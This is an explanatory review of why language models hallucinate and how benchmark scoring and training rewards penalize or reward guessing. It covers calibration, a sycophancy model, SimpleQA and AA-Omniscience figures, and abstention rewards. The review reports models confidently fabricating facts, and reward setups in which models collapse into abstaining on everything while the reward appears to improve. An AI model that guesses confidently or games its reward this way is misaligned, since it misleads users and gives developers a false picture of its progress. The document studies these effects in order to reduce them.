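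Consider again the calibrated model that gives one answer a probability of 0.4 and three others 0.2 each. If every right answer earns 1 point and every wrong one 0, the model does best by always giving the first answer. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. With a penalty of strength β, the best new probability of an answer y is proportional to

p(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

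where p(y) is its old probability and r(y) its average reward. In this example r is 0.4 for the first answer and 0.2 for the others. If β is 0.1, the first answer's probability rises to 83%, but it is still right only 40% of the time.

Even a grader who checks every fact will make a model overconfident if the score depends only on accuracy. With ordinary sampling, the model's error rate falls from 72% to 63%, because it picks the best answer more often. But a low probability no longer signals a likely error, and filters and other detectors rely on that signal.

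This calculation doesn't explain the whole loss of calibration in real models. Imitation could cause some of it, as Gao argued. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the chat format accounted for part of the rise in confident errors. Comparing a base model with a finished one can't separate these causes. Some families, like Tülu 3, are public at every training stage, so researchers could measure calibration after each one, but Naboulsi measured only fabrication.

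### When a judge compares two answers

Graders in preference training often don't check facts. Schulman said they approve what sounds convincing and sometimes lack the information to verify a claim. OpenAI's reward model at the time learned from rankings, so it could predict which of two answers people would prefer, but not how much better or more accurate that answer was.

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) shows that comparing answers can nevertheless encourage truthfulness under certain conditions. In its theoretical model, a judge hears from two speakers, an expert who knows the truth and a "quack" who knows nothing. The truth is a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The judge sees this number with an error of up to e in either direction and tries to pick the expert. Each speaker wants only to be picked.

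In the outcome that is best for the judge, the expert tells the truth. The quack gives random answers with the same distribution as true ones, much as DeepSeek-V3 gave plausible dates for Kalai's birthday. The judge rejects any answer that is too far from what she saw. A random answer survives with probability e − e²/3, which is 42% if e is 0.5. When both answers survive, she can't tell who the expert is and is right half the time, so with e at 0.5 she picks the expert in 79% of cases overall.

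When both answers survive the judge's check, she chooses the more extreme one. Answers near the middle of the range are more likely to survive, so if she chose at random, the quack would favor them. Her rule removes this advantage, which keeps the speakers from changing their behavior. In versions of the model where some truths are more common than others, or where the judge already trusts one speaker more, the quack does avoid extreme answers and gives safer ones. Hörner and Onuchic connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to say what users already believe.

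Human raters may not behave like this judge. Hörner and Onuchic cite evidence that people prefer answers that match their beliefs, whereas the judge has to favor the answer that seemed less likely in advance. Hörner and Onuchic also assume that exactly one speaker is an expert. In preference training, both answers often come from the same model, and when that model lacks the fact, both are guesses, so training rewards a guess whichever answer the rater prefers.

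The uninformed speaker also has no way to abstain, because every message in the main version of the theory is a number. Adding "I don't know" as an option would probably not help, since the judge wants to find the expert and a speaker who admits ignorance would always lose. Comparison can therefore reward a model for telling the truth when it knows it, but gives it no reason to abstain when it doesn't. The reward has to change for the model to benefit from abstaining, and only experiments that vary the reward during training can show how much fabrication that would prevent.

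## Grading that penalizes wrong answers

Developers compare finished models by their benchmark scores. When the score is accuracy, a technique that makes a model abstain more often tends to lower it. Kalai and colleagues point out that this gives developers who want to do well on leaderboards a reason not to use the technique. They propose taking points off for wrong answers and telling the model how large the penalty is.

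### Guessing under right-or-wrong scoring

Suppose a question earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. The test-taker has a list of n plausible answers and knows that at least one of them is right, but not which. Let p(r) be the probability it gives to answer r being right. Because at least one answer is right, these probabilities add up to at least 1:

Σᵣ p(r) ≥ 1.

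At least one of the n answers therefore has a probability of 1/n or more. Giving that answer earns at least 1/n points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the test-taker is.

The proof assumes that a right answer exists. If nobody could answer the question, a guess scores the same as abstaining, so the scoring still gives no reason to abstain.

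Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points. If the test-taker's best answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − L(1 − p).

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when p is greater than

t = L/(1 + L).

Kalai and colleagues call t the correctness threshold. A penalty of 1 point makes it 50%, a penalty of 3 makes it 75% and a penalty of 9 makes it 90%. A grader can get the same effect without negative scores by giving t points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer. An answer then scores p on average, so answering scores higher than abstaining when p is above t, as before. Kalai and colleagues trace the idea to a 1970 paper on when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it.

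Without a penalty, the model from the earlier example, which gives one answer a probability of 0.4 and three others 0.2 each, should give the first answer. With a penalty of L = 1, that answer would earn 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, so the model should abstain. But it can only do this if its probabilities are reliable. Training on accuracy alone can raise the 0.4 to 0.83 without making the answer right any more often, and the model would then answer and lose an average of 0.2 points per question.

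### Ten popular benchmarks

To find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is, Kalai and colleagues looked at the ten distinct benchmarks used by four well-known leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine give virtually no credit for "I don't know". They include MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are multiple-choice exams without that option; SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

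The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades answers to real users' requests on a 10-point scale. The grader is instructed to give 5 or 6 points to a fair answer that may contain factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to one that does not help the user. An abstention would probably get 3 or 4, so even this benchmark may favor guessing.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that gets every question wrong and states 0% confidence each time has a perfect calibration score.

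The survey covers only benchmarks featured on the best-known leaderboards. The organization behind one of these leaderboards, HELM, also runs a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer, but lists it on a separate safety leaderboard. Several of the ten benchmarks test mathematics, programming or following instructions, where a failed attempt may do less harm than an invented fact. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the launch announcement for a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers, argues that models should never make up facts but that an attempt at a new software feature can be useful even if it might not work.

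### Two small models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's figures for two of its small models show how much the models' ranking depends on the penalty for wrong answers. The first three columns below come from Kalai and colleagues' summary for general readers, and the scores are calculated from them. The last row is an imaginary model that always abstains.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with no penalty | Score with L = 1 |
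|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

o4-mini leads GPT-5-thinking-mini by 2 points when wrong answers carry no penalty, but trails it by 47 when each wrong answer deducts 1 point (L = 1). The two models tie at a penalty of about 0.04, and any larger penalty reverses the order. GPT-5-thinking-mini still scores below zero at L = 1 because it is wrong slightly more often than it is right, so by that standard it should have abstained even more.

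The *Nature* paper repeated the comparison with GPT-5-mini and got somewhat different rates. Under the usual prompt, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. The researchers then told both models that only correct answers earned credit, so they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini nearly stopped abstaining and overtook o4-mini, answering 21.8% correctly while o4-mini answered 20.2% correctly.

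This second run also indicates how well GPT-5-mini chose when to abstain. Under the usual prompt, 43% of the answers it gave were right. When told to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions, which added about 6 percentage points of right answers and 56 of wrong ones. So only about 9% of the answers it had withheld were right.

### A consistency check on four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues next tested whether the scoring rule would favor or discourage a simple fix, in which a model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. The model gives its first answer if they agree and otherwise says "I don't know". The researchers put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

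They ran this check with the usual prompt, which has no scoring information, and with an open rubric, which lists the credit for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The table gives the results with and without the check. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by about a point.

| Model | Right, usual prompt | Wrong, usual prompt | Score at L = 1, open rubric |
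|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For GPT-5, the check removed about 30 points of wrong answers but also 7 points of right ones. A developer who looks only at accuracy has a reason to reject the check, because accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, while one who uses the open rubric with a penalty of 1 has a reason to adopt it, because the score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models show the same pattern.

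Most of this reversal comes from the penalty rather than from telling the model about it. When the researchers applied the same penalty to GPT-5's answers under the usual prompt, the check raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28, an even larger gain. Stating the penalty raised the score from 0.05 to 0.18 without the check, but added only 0.02 with it.

The open rubric can also make accuracy a fairer test. When the rubric set no penalty for errors, the fix no longer lowered accuracy and raised it slightly for GPT-5, from 0.50 to 0.51. In this case, though, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers when they disagreed, instead of abstaining. The result shows that a developer can adapt the fix to each grading rule, but it doesn't show that the same check improves every score.

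In all cases but one, models also abstained more as the threshold and penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

This experiment supports the claim that accuracy rankings discourage a useful fix. Replacing some right answers with abstentions has to lower accuracy, so the experiment's contribution is to measure how much accuracy is lost in exchange for fewer wrong answers. That tradeoff is very favorable for three of the four models and less so for Claude.

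The experiment by Kalai and colleagues does not show that benchmarks caused the models to hallucinate, because they trained no models and changed only the prompts, the check and the scoring. They also don't document a developer rejecting such a fix because of its effect on accuracy. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so lower accuracy on one benchmark doesn't always prevent a release.

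OpenAI's summary states that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Under the proposed explanation, evaluations influence the choices developers make while building a model, and those choices lead to hallucinations. Testing this would require knowing what developers would have released under different scoring, which outsiders can't observe.

### Can a model tell when to abstain?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) rejects the incentive explanation. It argues that a transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cannot withhold an answer because it always computes a next word. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text rather than whether the model has learned a fact. Where the training text is sparse, it fills in a plausible detail without detecting that anything is missing. In the paper's view, rewarding abstention only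 teaches a model to write "I don't know" in contexts that resemble earlier examples of abstention.

A model can produce "I don't know" the same way it produces any other series of words, without a special mechanism. To use it well, the model needs a signal that correlates with being wrong, which can be purely statistical. GPT-5-mini's results suggest that it has such a signal, since its answers were right 43% of the time when it chose to answer and about 9% of the time when the prompt pushed it to answer. The studies of familiar-name features and of the margin between answering and abstaining also suggest that models have such a signal.

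These signals often fail. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku recognized Karpathy's name and credited him with someone else's paper. Ackermann and Emanuilov are therefore probably right that better scoring can't remove every hallucination. Kalai and colleagues don't claim that better scoring would give a model facts it lacks.

Ackermann and Emanuilov base their case partly on experiments with a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks a model's claims against a structured database and forces the model to abstain if it can't confirm them. In tests on US rivers and on philosophers, the program blocked every false answer, as one would expect since it already had the correct answers. The tests show that such a check can prevent false answers on the subjects its database covers, but not that other methods fail to reduce them. Ackermann and Emanuilov also report that the model kept giving some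 false answers when prompts or further training encouraged it to abstain. This is evidence that these methods can't eliminate false answers, but not that they can't greatly reduce them, as GPT-5 did with the consistency check.

### What users ask for and what they prefer

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, and that questions that don't state how answers will be graded are closer to ordinary use. In November 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. Each confidently gave a different wrong answer, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Making up what an acronym stands for does little harm, but making up an elevator's capacity limit could be dangerous, so a single confidence threshold can't suit both. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above declining to answer, and declining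 above a wrong answer, but don't specify by how much.

A developer could set a default threshold for ordinary conversations and a stricter one for areas such as medicine. Benchmark designers could also leave out the rubric and penalize each error according to the harm it would do. Kalai and colleagues mention this option but note that assessing different harms is hard.

A model that scores well under an open rubric might not do as well in ordinary use. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, which shows that such instructions can change a model's behavior. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions a penalty and still guess when it doesn't, so developers would need to test both situations.

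Users may also prefer confident answers, which would give companies a commercial reason to build models that guess even if every benchmark penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues' experiment did not measure users' preferences. People may like a confident answer only until they discover that it is wrong, so a company that wants to keep its users may prefer a model that abstains. That depends on how often users check. A strong preference for confident answers would support the idea that rewards favor guessing, but it would weaken the case that new benchmark scoring is enough to change those rewards.

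### A leaderboard with a penalty

Since November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has ranked them on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that deducts a point for each wrong answer. The first version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Models answer from memory, without web search. For example, they must give the heat content of a type of coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partly correct.

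If c is the number of correct answers, p partly correct, i incorrect and a abstentions, the score is

100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a).

This is the scoring rule with L = 1, multiplied by 100. The prompt is less explicit than an open rubric. It specifies that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not the size of the penalty for a wrong answer.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", defined as

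i/(p + i + a).

The denominator leaves out the correct answers. The rate is therefore the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and not the share of all questions. To get the error rate, one multiplies the hallucination rate by the share of questions that were not answered correctly:

error rate = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy).

At launch, for example, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest hallucination rates, 26%, but its accuracy was only 16%. It therefore answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, more than it answered correctly.

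The published rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 40%, because it answered wrongly on 20 of the 50 questions it didn't get right. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had abstained on, the rate rises to 20/30, or 67%, although it makes no new errors.

### Checking the figures for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon

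Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) confirms the widely repeated figures for GPT-5.5, an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate applies only to the 43% of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of all questions (86% of 43%) and abstained or gave a partly correct answer on the other 6%. Subtracting 37 from 57 gives 20, which matches the score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page that April.

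Some press reports have misread the rate. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* claims that GPT-5.5 gave 1.51 false answers for every correct one, apparently by dividing 86 by 57. The correct ratio is 37 to 57, or about 0.65. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but it gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%, so under that definition right and wrong answers would add up to 142% of the total.

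The 4.2% figure for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is harder to confirm. It appears in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), dated 7 November. But on 1 November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Carbon at 11% and a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, at 4%. Voss may have confused the two models, or Artificial Analysis may have revised Carbon's figure during that week.

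The page doesn't state Carbon's accuracy, but its score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 4.6% wrongly. A figure near 4.2% would therefore be roughly right as the share of all questions that Carbon answered wrongly. If 4.2% were instead a hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis defines it, Carbon would have answered less than 2% of all questions wrongly, assuming the same accuracy.

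### Have models become more cautious?

When Artificial Analysis launched the *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, only three of 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth. By late April 2026, the best score was 33, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. In early September, the benchmark's page listed GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43.

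The table converts the figures for eight models to shares of all questions. Where Artificial Analysis gives only two of the three quantities (accuracy, score and hallucination rate), the third follows from the formulas. Carbon's figures are from version 1.1 of the test, and the rest are from the original. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Score | Published or implied hallucination rate |
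|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 48% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 40% | 6% | 14 | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 34% | 26 | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

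A model can score higher without becoming more cautious. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 38 points more than Claude 4.1 Opus, with 31 of those points coming from additional right answers and 7 from fewer wrong ones, and it abstained much less. GPT-5.5 also made fewer errors than GPT-5 while abstaining less. Artificial Analysis attributes most of GPT-5.5's 14-point gain over GPT-5.4 to greater knowledge, with a modest reduction in hallucination.

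Google's models give the clearest sign of a change in behavior. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate fell by 38 points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy hardly changed (Artificial Analysis listed 56% and 55% for the two models in March 2026), so Gemini 3.1 Pro must have replaced many wrong answers with abstentions or partly correct ones. Carbon continued this trend, with a similar share of right answers and far fewer wrong ones.

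Google may have made this change because of the leaderboard, but the scores alone can't establish that. Some developers had begun to release more cautious models before AA-Omniscience existed. Two months before it came out, OpenAI published figures for GPT-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on half of the SimpleQA questions. Companies also had other reasons to reduce hallucinations, such as customer complaints, and they changed their training data, model sizes and post-training at the same time. There is no comparison group of developers who didn't know about the benchmark.

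The test may also exaggerate progress. Jackson and colleagues tried each question on models available in 2025 and used the results to keep the test difficult. This puts those models at a disadvantage against later ones, which were not used to select the questions. Because the prompt mentions wrong answers, a model can also score better by following instructions more closely, without becoming more cautious in ordinary use. Artificial Analysis also runs models at different effort settings, and the entries for Claude Fable mention a "fallback", which suggests that another model answered some of the questions.

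Changes to the benchmark make the latest scores hard to compare with earlier ones. Version 1.1, introduced in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions for it, half the original number. Most models score lower on this version, though Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46. Carbon's score of 54 therefore can't be compared directly with the 44 that GPT-6 Astra scored in September.

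Memorized test questions are a less likely explanation. Artificial Analysis has published a tenth of the original questions, and developers could have used them in training. But across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions in version 1.1 differed by an average of only 0.2 points, and the public questions were, if anything, slightly harder for the models.

A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself mean that a model is useful. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%. Its accuracy is not among the highest, and it probably reached 1% by declining to answer nearly every question. Kalai and colleagues give a similar example in their summary for OpenAI, in which a small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in that language, while a model that knows some has to judge how confident it is.

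### How much the penalty counts

Kalai and colleagues argue that adding another hallucination test will do little as long as the main scores reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has gone partway toward their proposal by including AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, a combined score that developers quote when they release models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, for instance, cites the index and lists AA-Omniscience as one of the index's ten parts.

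In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave accuracy on AA-Omniscience 8% of the weight in the index and avoiding hallucination 4%. Cutting GPT-5.5's hallucination rate from 86% to Claude Opus 4.7's 36% would have added 2 points to GPT-5.5's index score. Matching GPT-5.5's accuracy would have added about 0.9 points to Opus 4.7's score. Together, the two parts favored Opus 4.7, the more cautious model, by only about a point. The weights have since risen to 10% and 5%.

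GPT-5.5 took first place on an earlier version of the index in April, 3 points ahead of its nearest rivals, even though one part of the index penalized wrong answers. The model rarely abstained and had a hallucination rate of 86%.

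## Rewarding abstention during training

A training reward changes the model itself, whereas a benchmark penalty affects which finished model a developer prefers. Researchers can therefore train copies of one model with different rewards and compare how often they guess, an experiment that Naboulsi's study of citations lacked.

### A reward for "I don't know"

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model writes several answers to each training question, and a program or a second model checks them against a reference answer and assigns rewards. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average for the answers to the same question, then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

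The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which favors guessing over abstaining just as accuracy scores do. Suppose a developer instead gives 1 for a right answer, r for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. The model should answer when this is more than r, which means when

p > (r + λ)/(1 + λ).

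This is the correctness threshold from benchmark scoring, with a reward for abstention added. Under the usual reward, r and λ are both 0, so the threshold is 0.

When λ is 1, the model in the earlier example, whose best answer has a 40% chance of being right, earns −0.2 on average by answering. It should answer if abstaining earns −0.25, which puts the threshold at 37.5%, but abstain if abstaining earns 0, which raises the threshold to 50%. With λ at 1, setting the abstention reward r to 2t − 1 produces any threshold t. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on abstention training, describes a method by Wu and colleagues that uses this formula and lets the user choose t.

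### Raising the reward in two small models

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept λ at 1 and varied r. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each question had four options plus "I don't know". The table gives the results as percentages of test questions, with thresholds calculated from the formula.

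| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite right | Granite wrong | Granite abstained | Qwen right | Qwen wrong | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 | 48.6 | 6.6 | 65.4 | 27.3 | 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

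The most likely of four answer options always has at least a 25% chance of being right, so abstaining is never the better choice when r, the reward for abstaining, is −0.5. Neither model abstained at that setting, and both abstained more as r rose.

Both models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. Granite's accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 48% before training to 71% with r at 0, and Qwen's rose from 71% to 82% with r at 0.3. If they had abstained at random, this accuracy would have stayed the same. But with r at 0.3, Qwen also gave 17 points fewer right answers than before training, along with 17 points fewer wrong ones. With r at 0, its right answers fell by 10 points and it made about as many errors as before. The test set had only about 100 questions, so a difference of 10 points could be due to chance.

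Granite's total abstention makes sense given the reward. It earned 0.30 points per question, and the more selective behavior Granite learned with r at 0 would have earned only 0.32 under the same reward. A developer watching only the reward would barely notice that the model had stopped answering questions.

### When a model never tries abstaining

A model can learn from a reward only if it sometimes earns it. On MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems without answer options, Granite abstained on 0.03% of questions before training. Jha and colleagues sampled eight answers per question, so at that rate only about one group of eight in 400 would contain an abstention. The algorithm has no abstention to reinforce in the other groups, whatever r is. After reinforcement learning with r at −0.25, Granite didn't abstain on any test question, though its right answers rose from 46% to 66% and its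 wrong answers fell from 54% to 34%.

So that Granite would sometimes abstain during reinforcement learning, the researchers first trained it on example answers, 30% of which they had replaced at random with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with r at −0.5, this version answered 35% of the MATH questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 39%. Jha and colleagues point out that it made half as many errors as the untrained model. But compared with the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, its share of right answers was 31 percentage points lower and its share of wrong answers only 8 points lower. It averaged a reward of about −0.1 per question, while the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, which never abstained, would have averaged 0.32 under the same scoring. Random examples may teach a model to abstain regardless of whether it can solve the problem.

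### Changing only the reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) came closer to a controlled test of the incentive explanation in *TruthRL*. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and compared two rewards. The two-way reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The three-way reward changed only the score for an abstention, to 0, which raises the confidence threshold for answering from 0 to 50%. The table shows the results on CRAG test questions, with abstentions and the last column calculated from the published rates.

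| Setting | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | 47% |
| From memory | Two-way reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% | 43% |
| From memory | Three-way reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 70% |
| With retrieved documents | None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| With retrieved documents | Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
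| With retrieved documents | Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |

When answering from memory, the model trained with the three-way reward gave wrong answers 41 percentage points less often than the one trained with the two-way reward, and right answers only 4 points less often. If the two models would otherwise have given similar answers, about 9% of the withheld answers would have been right, which would mean the model chose fairly well when to abstain. The researchers also tested both models, with retrieved documents, on hard questions that almost no method could answer. The model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 84.5% of these, while the one trained with the two-way reward was wrong on nearly all of them.

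The improvement came from more right answers as well as more abstention. On questions that ask the model to compare two given options, which tend to lead to guesses, wrong answers fell from 39.8% before training to 16.5% after. Abstentions rose by only 4 points, so most of the reduction came from additional right answers.

The three-way reward also did better than training on example answers that say "I don't know" wherever the model lacks the fact. Wei and colleagues tried this training with Qwen2.5-7B, labeling a question as unknown if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. Answering from memory across four question sets, the model trained on these labels was right on 9.8% of questions and wrong on 11.3%. Qwen2.5-7B trained with the three-way reward was right on 18.6% and wrong on 12.9%. The labels are fixed before training, whereas the reward depends on what the model can answer at each step.

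The researchers also trained Llama with documents and an abstention reward, r, of −0.5 or 0.5. Raising r from 0 to 0.5 cut wrong answers by 4 points and right answers by 6. This roughly matches the formula, since the threshold rises from 50% to 75% and the newly withheld answers should be right more often than not. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 works best, but they score models by right answers minus wrong ones, which is the reward with r at 0. If an abstention counted as half a right answer, the model trained with r at 0.5 would score slightly higher.

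The reward also depends on a reliable checker. When the researchers replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based program, Llama abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. Such a program can reject a correct answer because of its wording, which makes answering look riskier than it is.

Larger models gained less. When the models were given documents, the three-way reward reduced Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers on CRAG by 24 percentage points from the untrained model's rate, but reduced Llama-3.3-70B's by only 9, from 26.4% to 17.3%. The larger model made fewer errors before training, and its share of right answers hardly changed. Llama-3.3-70B is the largest model in any of these experiments but is well behind today's frontier models.

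### Penalties that silence a model

A large enough penalty can make a model stop answering. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) varied the penalty λ on logic puzzles. Without a penalty, models answered about 15% of the puzzles wrongly and almost never abstained. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to below 1%, but a penalty of 20, which sets the threshold at 95%, made the models abstain on every puzzle.

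Che, Yuan and colleagues argue in *Abstention as an Action* (2026) that training can make a model stop answering even when it has answers worth giving. If the model starts by answering nearly everything and its average answer loses points, training lowers its general tendency to answer, including on questions it would get right. As answers become rare, the reward has less influence on the model, and so does the penalty that normally keeps it close to its starting point. Meanwhile, the average reward rises toward zero, which looks like progress. In a test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took fewer than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. Their proof covers simplified models and does not fully extend to an ordinary transformer.

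Granite's results fit this account. Before training, 48% of its answers were right, just below the 50% threshold when r is 0 and far below the 65% threshold when r is 0.3. Qwen started at 71%, above both thresholds, and kept answering. But low starting accuracy doesn't always lead to collapse. Llama started at 47% when answering CRAG questions from memory, and it still answered more than half of them after training with the three-way reward.

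Standard GRPO can also change the intended penalty, because it divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight contains seven abstentions worth 0 and one wrong answer worth −4.5. After the division, the wrong answer counts as −√7, or about −2.6, and it would count the same if the penalty were 1 or 20. When abstentions dominate, the algorithm therefore behaves as if λ were 1, so a developer who chose 4.5 to get a threshold of 82% gets a threshold of 50% instead.

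Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, used a version of GRPO without this division. Their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was right on 70% of the school mathematics problems it answered, so answering everything should break even at a penalty of about 2.3. The model kept answering with a penalty of about 3, but stopped in both runs with a penalty of about 9. The researchers attribute the first result to accuracy improving during training, which can make answering worthwhile again if it happens before the model stops answering.

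### Rewarding accurate confidence

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a developer who trains with a fixed penalty generally has to retrain the model if errors become more or less harmful. The developer can instead train the model to state its confidence, then choose the threshold afterwards. Che and colleagues recommend this to avoid collapse, because the model answers every question during training.

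Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested such a method, which they call RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q equals p, where it is p². The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer and stating the true probability that it is right. If p is 0.4, stating 40% confidence gives an average reward of 0.16, while stating 100% gives −0.2.

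The first term, c, keeps the model from benefiting by answering wrongly on purpose. Without it, a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would lose nothing, while an answer with a 40% chance of being right, given with 40% confidence, would lose 0.24 on average. With the term included, the deliberately wrong answer scores 0 and the honest one averages 0.16.

The researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

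| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training on correctness only, the model's calibration error equals its error rate on both groups of questions, as expected if it claimed certainty nearly every time. Calibration error fell on HotpotQA, probably because accuracy rose while confidence stayed high. Damani and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration is therefore true only on the other six datasets.

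The reward affected calibration more than the prompt did. When the model trained only on correctness was prompted to analyze its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when prompted to skip that analysis.

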